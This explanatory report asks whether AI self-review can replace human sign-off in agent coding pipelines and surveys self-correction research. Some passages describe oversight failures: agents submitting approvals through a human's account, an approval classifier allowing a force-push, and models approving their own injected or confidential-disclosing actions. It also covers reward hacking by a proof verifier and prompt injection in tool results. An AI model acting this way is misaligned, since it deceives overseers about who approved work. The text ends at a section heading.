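# Can a model's review of its own work replace human sign-off in production agent pipelines?

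## What a human sign-off does and what counts as self-review

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files or running commands, and picks its next step after reading the results. An agent pipeline is a chain of such steps that finishes a task, such as fixing a software bug. Pipelines that act on live systems have usually included a human sign-off, where work stops until a named person approves it. Self-review is a check of a model's work by the same model or another instance of it. Some companies now use model review where a person used to approve the work.

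The pressure to replace human sign-off comes from the volume of code. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, Wang (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, merged about 2,500 changes a day into its shared code repository in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. People cannot read that much code line by line.

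### Where a person can approve a change

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to stop an online shop from charging customers twice when the payment page reloads. The first approval point comes while the agent is working. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Each of these permission prompts covers one action.

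When the agent has a fix, it opens a pull request on GitHub, a platform where teams store code and work on it together. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. If the agent is GitHub's own Copilot, a person must also press a button before the automated workflows that build and test the code start, because those workflows may have access to secrets such as login tokens. The person is deciding whether the code is safe to run, with little regard to its quality. In March 2026 GitHub let administrators turn off the button-press requirement because, according to its *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), waiting for a person slows down feedback on whether the tests pass.

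Most developers use "sign-off" to mean approval of a pull request. A project can require one or more approvals before a change joins the main code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* bars the person who asked Copilot for the change from supplying a required approval, so it must come from another reviewer. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces a feature that lets administrators count approvals from Copilot's reviewer, so the other reviewer no longer has to be human. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths.

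Merging can be a separate step, done by a person, a script or a queue that reruns the checks. For the last step, release, a project can name up to six people or teams and require approval from one of them before the code goes to a live system, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*. The project can also bar whoever started the deployment from approving it.

The Claude Code team has automated most of this process. Before a pull request exists, the agent runs the tests and a second agent reads the change. On the pull request, one model review looks for bugs and another for security problems, and an open finding from either blocks the merge. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. After the merge, employees use the change before customers do, and the team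 can often turn it off with a switch. Because a person may approve a change at one stage and not at another, a claim that a company has removed sign-off is of little use unless the company specifies the stage.

### Three jobs in one approval

An approval of the payment fix can do three things. It can find errors, as when the reviewer notices that the fix also blocks customers who mean to buy the same thing twice. It can settle whether the agent has the authority to change the payment code at all. And it can make a particular person answerable, so that if customers lose money next week, that person has to explain it and put it right.

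Reviewers were splitting approval into parts before coding agents existed. Google's published account of its code review describes three approvals for every change. A colleague confirms that the code does what its author says, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs there, and an engineer certified in the programming language checks style and good practice. One person usually gives all three, so the separate parts are easy to overlook.

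Spotting a problem and judging whether an action is authorised are separate tasks, and a model can succeed at the first while failing at the second. Anthropic built an approval classifier, a model call that allows or blocks an agent's proposed action in place of a person, and then examined dangerous actions that it had let through. In most of those cases, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the existing history of the code. Being better at finding bugs would not have prevented this mistake. In the product described in Anthropic's *Code Review*, by contrast, agents post bugs as comments on a pull request, ranked by severity, but cannot approve or block it.

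Answerability is the hardest of the three to hand to a model, for reasons unrelated to skill. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Only a human can legally certify this, and the human submitter takes full responsibility for the contribution.

A team can remain accountable for code that no person clearly approved, as Chung and Hassan (2026) point out in *Collaborator or Assistant?*. They separate endorsement, which is accepting a particular change, from accountability, which is responsibility for the code once it is merged. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reviewers of AI-written pull requests valued clear statements of who owns the change, though this finding rests on reported preferences rather than observed reviews.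 Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which proposes agent sign-off as the normal gate for merging, reserves human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

Code review has other benefits. Google ranks keeping code understandable to other engineers above catching bugs, and Wang counts shared knowledge of the codebase as half of what review is for. These are good reasons for people to read code, but weaker reasons to hold up work until someone has, since a team can also learn from a change after it merges.

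### Forms of review in order of independence

A reviewer is more independent the less it shares with whatever produced the work. Software engineering had a version of this idea long before language models. NASA's *IV&V Overview* cites a definition from the engineering body IEEE that divides independence into technical, managerial and financial. For models, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) proposes four dimensions: whether the reviewer has seen the conversation that produced the work, whether it remembers earlier rounds of review, whether it is subordinate to the author, and whether it is a different model. The forms of review that matter in practice are listed below, roughly from least to most independent.

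| Form of review | What the reviewer has in front of it | Self-review? | External feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Everything, including its own earlier reasoning | Yes | No |
| Fresh-context review | The finished work, without the conversation | Yes | No |
| Separate call on part of the record | For example, the user's requests and the agent's actions | Yes, if the model is the same | No |
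| Different model | Usually the finished work | No | Only another model's judgement |
| Tests or a proof checker | The work, run or checked mechanically | No, unless the agent wrote the tests | Yes |

The least independent form of self-review is asking the model to check what it has just written. If the model then revises its answer using only its own judgement, researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, distinguish it from correction with external information, such as the output of a code executor, a proof assistant or a person. The weakness of this form is that the agent's earlier decisions are still in the conversation when the review starts. For example, the agent may have decided early on that page reloads were the only cause of double charges.

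A fresh-context review hides the original conversation from the reviewer. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a new session of the same model receives only the finished work and a standard review prompt. The idea is more convincing than the evidence so far. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Fresh sessions scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, too small a gap to rule out chance. Fresh sessions clearly beat a second review in the same conversation, which scored 21.7%, so repeating the review there seems to be the worst of these options. Hiding the conversation also doesn't remove everything the two instances share. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models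 in a fresh context were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers.

Anthropic's approval classifier, for example, is a separate call that receives only part of the record, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because it could persuade the classifier to approve an action it should block, and removes tool results because a web page or file might contain planted instructions. Without the tool results, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to delete or made it up. This form is better suited to checking whether the user authorized an action than a fresh-context review of the finished work alone, which does not include the user's request. Anthropic described the classifier as running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is self-review when the agent also runs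 on that model, and close to self-review when the agent runs on another Claude model.

Having a different model review the work has helped less in tests than one might expect. When Song had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 review work by Claude Opus 4.6, it did not do significantly better than a fresh session of Opus. The two models did find partly different errors, and one review by each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Opus sessions. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come mainly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. Adding more models also has limits. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine model judges were so correlated that the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items.

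Unlike all of these, tests and proof checkers produce a fact about the work. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof by fixed rules. A test runs the code and compares the result with an expected one, so it is useful only if that expectation is right. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 consecutive requests on real software projects and graded the results with hidden tests. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. When agents received a message from outside saying only that verification had failed, and had one attempt at repair after each failed request, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Starting afresh on the same code without the message did not help.

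For the purpose of replacing a human reviewer, tests that an agent writes for its own work count as self-review, because the agent writes them from the same understanding of the task as its code. Tests that someone else writes from the requirements count as external feedback. In a study of code repairs after changes to software interfaces, *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) found that a model that misreads a release note tends to write tests that agree with the misreading. However, tests by the same model let through 16.1% of wrong repairs on average, compared with 18.7% for tests by other models, which gives no sign that models are especially likely to miss their own errors when they write tests. The capability of the test-writer seems to have mattered more.

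### Miss rate, false alarm rate and base rate

The miss rate and the false alarm rate describe how well a reviewer, human or model, separates good items from bad. The miss rate, often called the false negative rate, is the share of bad items that the reviewer lets through. The false alarm rate, often called the false positive rate, is the share of good items that the reviewer blocks. The base rate is the share of all items that are bad before review.

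Take 10,000 agent actions of which 20 are dangerous, a base rate of 0.2%, and a reviewer with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 18 | 100 | 118 |
| Allowed | 2 | 9,880 | 9,882 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The reviewer stops 18 of the 20 dangerous actions, but about 85% of what it blocks is harmless. A person who handles the blocked actions will therefore mostly see false alarms and may stop taking them seriously. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this reviewer, because it is right 99% of the time, while one that approved everything would be right 99.8% of the time.

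If 200 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous, the same reviewer lets 20 of them through, and most of its blocks (180 of about 278) are correct. To estimate how many dangerous actions will get through in production, an organisation therefore needs its own base rate as well as the miss rate from a laboratory test, where perhaps half the items are bad. A decision also has to account for the harm each miss does, because deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer database both count as one miss.

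### What to compare self-review with

Whether self-review can replace sign-off has to be settled separately for finding errors, authorizing changes, and being answerable for them. Error-finding can be tested by giving the model and human reviewers the same changes and comparing their miss rates and false alarm rates. Authority depends partly on what people delegate. An administrator who lets Copilot approve changes to the documentation folder has made that decision in advance, and the remaining test is whether the model stays within it. Lowering a model's miss rate does not make it answerable for the changes it approves. A company could reasonably give the model most of the error-finding, delegate authority for a list of low-risk files, and still name an owner for every change.

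The measurement should also compare the model's review with the review people actually do, rather than with that of a careful expert who has plenty of time. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. It describes its classifier as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off, but arguably a step back for people who check every action carefully.

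The amount of human review also varies across pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review and people often steered the agent without independently reviewing its code. But it also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Chung and Hassan reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests, nearly all from the middle of 2025, before Copilot could approve anything. People held almost all the authority to merge, yet 76.5% of the pull requests made with OpenAI's tools and 37.6% of those made with Claude Code went from first draft to merge or closure with no recorded review stage.

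Even a recorded approval may not mean that a person made the decision. Repository logs show which account acted, and *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup where agents submitted approvals through a human's account. To find out what it would lose by removing sign-off, an organisation therefore has to test its current reviewers on changes with known faults, because the number of approvals does not show how many faults the reviewers catch.

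## Asking a model to check its own answer, from the 2023 experiments to now

The simplest replacement for a human reviewer is a second prompt that asks the model to look for mistakes in its own answer. Researchers have mostly tested this on questions with known answers, so they can count how many wrong answers the review corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. The early results were poor, but later results are better, mainly on tasks where an answer is easy to check or where developers have trained the model to check it.

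### The 2023 experiments

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, mainly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and the other models answered a random 200 questions from each. Each model answered a question, followed an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then answered again using its review. It reviewed and revised each answer at most twice.

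| Model | Question set | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
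| Llama 2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Every model was less accurate after reviewing its answers than before. Some of the drops were small (GPT-4-Turbo ended with three fewer correct answers out of 200 on GSM8K), but none of the three review prompts that Huang and colleagues tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 improved accuracy.

The losses came from right answers that the models changed to wrong ones. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and its revisions turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. For GPT-4, Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculated from the published totals that between 8 and 17 right answers became wrong. GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 183 after one revision, a net loss of eight, and it could have corrected at most nine answers because only nine were wrong to begin with.

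Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same question sets, including about 15 percentage points on CommonSenseQA. In those studies, the researchers checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the revisions once it was right. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice question even random switching would eventually reach the right option. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%, instead of falling to 41.8% without it. An agent in production has no answer key, although good tests can partly substitute for one.

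Huang and colleagues found two other problems with the earlier evidence. In one writing task, the first prompt did not clearly ask the model to use every concept on a list, and the review prompt then made up for this. With a clear first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. The other problem was the extra computation that review uses. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's math answers, using nine responses per question, they scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Self-review should therefore have to beat both the model's first answer and other uses of the same amount of computation.

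### When revision raises accuracy

Whether revision helps depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, f the fix rate (the share of wrong answers that revision makes right) and b the break rate (the share of right answers that revision makes wrong). After revision, p(1 − b) of the answers are still right and another (1 − p)f have become right. Accuracy therefore changes by (1 − p)f − pb, and it rises only if

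(1 − p)f > pb.

Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, then reviews them, fixing 30% of its wrong answers and breaking 2% of its right ones. It fixes 15 answers and breaks 19, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.6%, even though the fix rate is 15 times the break rate. Reitich calculates that at 95% accuracy, the fix rate must be more than 19 times the break rate for revision to help. If the model breaks more than about 5.3% of its right answers at that accuracy, no fix rate can make up for it. At 75% accuracy, the fix rate only has to be more than three times the break rate, so the same revision step would raise accuracy to 81%.

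Rearranging the inequality shows that revision helps only when p is below f/(f + b), which is 93.75% in this example. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that the two rates stay constant from round to round, in which case repeated revision moves accuracy towards f/(f + b) from either side. More rounds would therefore raise the weaker model's accuracy towards 93.75% and lower the stronger model's towards the same figure.

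Measured rates can be close to those in the example. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 1,319 GSM8K problems. In revising its answers, the model corrected 27 of its 99 wrong ones and made 31 of its 1,220 right ones wrong, for a net loss of four. A token limit cut many of its reasoning traces short, so the rates might differ with a higher limit.

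*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures self-correction by the share of wrong answers a model fixes and the share of right answers it breaks. Its results show why a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how careful a reviewer is. On GSM8K, the small model Llama 3 8B broke 8.3% of its right answers, yet its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% because it had many errors to fix. GPT-4 Turbo broke only 3.2%, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Rewording the prompt mostly improved one rate while worsening the other. Prompting Llama 3 8B to be more critical raised its average fix rate across three question sets from 29% to 49%, but also raised its break rate from 9% to 32%.

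Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, which more often set up the problem wrongly. Over three rounds, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors and DeepSeek corrected about 20%. If this pattern is general, better models need a higher ratio of fixes to breaks and have more trouble reaching it.

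A pipeline can avoid the break rate by using the review only to decide whether to accept the work or send it to a person. A false alarm then takes that person's time and attention but leaves the right answer intact. The inequality applies when the model can replace its own work.

### Why a second look goes wrong

A model has to notice an error before it can fix it. In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in self-correction was producing good feedback. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone let models correct themselves on general tasks, except those with unusually helpful properties, such as answers that split into parts the model can check one at a time. Correction did work when models received reliable external feedback, or when developers fine-tuned them for it on large amounts of data.

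In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (December 2024), Zhang, Qiu and colleagues asked models yes/no questions and then prompted them with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." GPT-4o abandoned 11.3% of its right answers, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview 13.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B 58.8%. One type of failure was wavering, with GPT-3.5 changing 81.3% of its answers more than six times over ten rounds. Another was prompt bias. When a model overturned a right answer, the request to reconsider tended to influence the output more than the question did. Inside Llama 3 8B, "Are you sure?" had nearly the same effect as "You are wrong", so a request that a person would read as neutral may act as a hint that the answer is bad.

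On longer tasks, the paper describes three further patterns, named after human biases. In overthinking, the model keeps planning instead of acting. In cognitive overload, it loses track of details in a long prompt, such as the required format for a command. In perfectionism, it spoils a working solution by trying to improve it. For example, a model in a simulated house moved two pillows to a sofa one at a time, but on its second attempt it tried to carry both at once, which the simulation did not allow. These names describe behavior in the logs and don't explain its cause. Still, the risk of spoiling a working solution matters for agents, which may have finished the job before the review starts. On the second attempt, GPT-4o failed 76.6% of the household tasks it had completed the first time.

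People seem to benefit more than models from reviewing an answer. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave non-expert people and five models the same questions, showed them an earlier answer and let them revise it. On multiple-choice math, people's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while no model's changed by more than 1.4 points. For most of the models, revising was statistically indistinguishable from answering the question afresh. When guessing a film rating from the text of a review, people became more accurate and every model became less accurate. People's revisions also helped, or at least did no net harm, in nearly every case where the first answer came from a model. Most of the models were from 2024, though Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. However, the people in this experiment were answering questions,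 not working through a queue of approvals.

### Good feedback still leaves errors

If models' only problem were noticing their errors, they would fix them once given an accurate explanation. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and a full solution where one existed, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model could then try again, up to ten times in all.

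Detailed feedback helped a lot. On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3%, which was 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But all the models levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best were 15–25% short on AIME and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong, with and without extended thinking. Depending on the task, o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of these errors to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Neither the model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject explained the failures. Accuracy improved when answers the model had already tried were ruled out, but it still fell short.

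More recent models have the same weakness. In *CCTU* (2026), when agents broke rules about how to use their tools and received detailed feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of the errors and the other models corrected fewer than 60%. Outside information still helps. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models resolved problems in 9% to 35% more cases with user feedback than without it, and smaller models gained the most. An agent pipeline needs to check the repaired work separately, because a correct review comment does not guarantee a correct fix.

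### Which methods and tasks show gains

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (October 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods on commonsense questions, math and code, using about 100 questions from each set. The table shows the average change across models for five methods, counting Reflexion with and without outside tools separately. RCI asks the model to criticise its answer and try again. CoVe has it write and answer questions that check its draft. Reflexion has it reflect on earlier attempts, and RARR looks up evidence before revising.

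| Question set | Accuracy with a plain prompt | RCI | CoVe | Reflexion, no tools | Reflexion, with tools | RARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 80.8% | −1.1 | +2.3 | −11.2 | +7.2 | +4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0% | −3.7 | −1.4 | −16.1 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 18.6% | +1.4 | +18.9 | +0.7 | +8.3 | +18.3 |
| GSM8K (math) | 86.5% | +0.5 | +5.8 | −18.8 | +3.4 | +2.5 |
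| AQUA (math) | 61.2% | +5.9 | +9.9 | −12.9 | +7.0 | +5.6 |
| MATH | 75.1% | −0.2 | +4.2 | −10.1 | +6.2 | +7.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 72.7% | −5.3 | +4.3 | not tested | not tested | +4.6 |

RCI is one of the methods whose early gains depended on the answer key, and it does little without the key. Asking specific checking questions works better than asking for general criticism, and giving the model tools makes Reflexion helpful rather than harmful. The large gains on GPQA deserve some suspicion because the starting score was only 18.6%. If the benchmark kept GPQA's usual four options, guessing would score about 25%, which suggests that some of the "errors" were answer-formatting problems.

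CorrectBench also measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its three hardest question sets. With CoVe, the model fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers and broke 7.5% of its right ones. By the inequality, those rates improve accuracy only if the model starts below about 84%. With RARR, it fixed 47.1% and broke 4.5%, which raises the limit to about 91%. DeepSeek-V3, which the benchmark classes as a reasoning model, started with high scores and gained little from further correction.

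Tests from 2026 overturn the 2023 result most clearly on problems with explicit constraints. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on SAT problems, in which the model must find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. When the models revised their answers without outside help, scores rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Neither Haiku nor Gemini changed a right answer to a wrong one.

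Results on general reasoning are mixed. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Haiku changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% had been right at first, so it lost more than a third of its right answers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 84.0% to 85.1%, which could be chance. Across BBEH tasks, revision tended to help more where answers were easier to verify. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote among fresh answers, so Huang and colleagues' objection about compute still applies to their gains.

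The old result holds up best on yes/no questions about a passage of text. Among the open-weight models that Zhang tested in 2026, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 on these questions, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Zhang also trained small predictors to decide when a model should revise. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes/no questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On the causal test, though, the predictor for another model blocked all of a 28-point gain from revision, so each combination of model and task needs its own test.

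### Training a model to check itself

Even a little training can change how a model responds to a request to reconsider. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples in which it kept a right answer. It then stopped changing right answers to wrong ones on yes/no questions, and the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones on programming problems fell from 21.9% to 7.0%. It still failed 68.1% of the household tasks it had previously completed. A more ambitious method, SCoRe, teaches correction over several attempts through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *AhaPro* (2026), from November, cites SCoRe but still describes self-correction without external feedback as unreliable.

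The strongest evidence that training can produce a useful self-check comes from work on mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) began with a model that could improve a proof when a separate verifier pointed out the flaws. When the model assessed its own proofs, it tended to rate them correct even where the verifier easily found errors.

Researchers first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons, so they trained a second model to check whether the flaws it reported were real. They then trained a proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it. About three-quarters of the reward depended on the proof and the rest on the assessment, so admitting a flaw earned more reward than hiding it. The model could earn the most reward by finding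 and fixing as many problems as it could before finishing.

The final model both wrote and checked proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified the real flaws in its own work. It judged its own answers much better than the 2023 models did, and a model needs that ability to sign off on its own work.

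Models may not need special training to correct their own answers. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a 2025 system by Huang and Yang that reached gold-medal level by having publicly available models verify and refine their proofs. It also describes Nomos, which did very well on the 2025 Putnam by scoring many parallel attempts, without revising them in response to feedback. Some of what looks like self-correction may therefore come from choosing well among attempts.

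It's unclear how far this success carries over to ordinary agent work. A proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it, and mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a flaw. Code is similar in some ways, because tests can check part of what it does. OpenAI has built a code reviewer on the same model that writes the code. But the decision to delete a customer's account may depend on facts that appear nowhere in the agent's work, and rechecking that work would not reveal them, however many times it was done.

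## Whether models overlook their own mistakes

A model might overlook a mistake in its own work for at least three reasons. It may lack the knowledge to see that the work is wrong. It may be committed to what it has already written, and so accept a mistake that it would catch elsewhere. Or it may favour a familiar style, which its own work always has. Each reason calls for a different remedy. For example, reviewing the work in a fresh conversation should reduce the model's commitment to it, but won't supply knowledge the model lacks.

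### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests for commitment by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui starts the model's reply with the wrong answer and lets the model continue. Tsui doesn't ask the model to look for mistakes in either version. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't explain why it missed the second one.

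The errors came from 286 very simple questions, 1,313 GSM8K word problems in which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder math problems that a version of GPT-4 had got wrong on its own. Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that answer without reasoning at length first, and calculated a blind spot for each:

blind spot = 1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

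A model has a blind spot of zero if it corrects errors in its own replies as often as the same errors in a user's message, and a blind spot of 100% if it corrects only the user's errors. The average was 64.5%, so the models corrected their own errors roughly a third as often as the user's. The table gives results for eight of the models on the hardest problems, with blind spots calculated from the accuracies that Tsui published. The last column shows results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error before letting the model continue.

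| Model | Corrected in user's message | Corrected in own reply | Blind spot | Corrected in own reply after "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9% | 24.6% | 31% | 46.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.0% | 45.5% | 36% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 39% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.6% | 34.8% | 56% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 15.4% | 75% | 43.8% |
| Phi-4 | 71.4% | 9.2% | 87% | 32.8% |
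| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 8.3% | 89% | 52.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49.6% | 1.6% | 97% | 27.0% |

A small blind spot doesn't make a model a good reviewer. Llama 3.3 70B has the smallest in the table largely because it was also poor at correcting the user's errors. Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small have large blind spots because they often ended the reply without adding anything, which Tsui counted as a failure to correct. A reviewer in a pipeline has to return a verdict, so it can't fail in quite this way.

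Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the GSM8K problems, the models corrected 18.3% of errors in their own replies without it and 79.6% with it, compared with 88.1% when the error was in the user's message. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Only 5–10% of the examples in common instruction datasets contain words like "wait" or "hold on" that introduce a correction, while most examples written by reasoning models do. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and turning on thinking mode removed most of it in the Qwen3 models.

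The benchmark doesn't establish that "Wait" makes self-review safe. Every item starts with an error, so the results don't measure how often the word would lead a model to abandon a right answer, as "Are you sure?" often did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

### Rating a patch in the conversation that produced it

Tsui tested models on errors that other models had made. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, mostly on their own work. In the main test, a model wrote a code patch for a real software issue and rated how likely it was to be correct. It gave the rating in the same reply, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a fresh context where the patch appeared in the user's message. The software project's tests showed which patches worked.

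AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn, and 0.89 in the same reply as the patch. Outside the fresh context, ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which makes the model worse at stopping bad code.

Some of the other shifts were larger. In one test, a patch had followed a prompt injection (an instruction planted in material the agent reads), and models were five times as likely to approve it when they reviewed it as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had disclosed the document itself earlier. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

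This experiment separates the three explanations better than any other here. The same model rates the same patch each time, so the difference can't come from the model's knowledge or the patch's style. Statements about who wrote the patch also seem to matter little. In a fresh context, they typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The ratings changed when the patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn.

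However, placing work in a model's earlier turn wasn't always enough to produce the bias. When Khullar and colleagues put GPT-5's patches in Claude Sonnet 4's earlier turn, Claude's AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was generally strongest when the model had produced the work itself, so something recognizable in the work probably contributes. "Commitment" therefore describes the behavior more than it explains the cause.

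A reviewer could do well on other models' patches and much worse on its own, so counting how many bad patches it catches from various sources could overstate how well it reviews its own work. This difference may also explain why Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning, while the reasoning models Tsui tested had almost no blind spot. Tsui used other models' errors, where the bias tends to be weak. Both experiments used short tasks, and neither measured what happens after an agent has worked in one conversation for hours.

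Reviewing in a fresh context avoids this bias with little extra effort, but it does not necessarily catch more errors. Song found no significant gain over a single review in the original conversation. One possible reason is that Song planted the errors after Claude had written the work, so they were not Claude's own mistakes. Fresh reviews found 40% of the critical errors, compared with 32% for reviews in the original conversation, but they found fewer of the major and minor ones, and Song did not test these differences for significance. Even in a fresh context, Claude missed nearly three-quarters of all the errors, which suggests that commitment to its earlier work was not the main obstacle.

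### When a model compares its own work with someone else's

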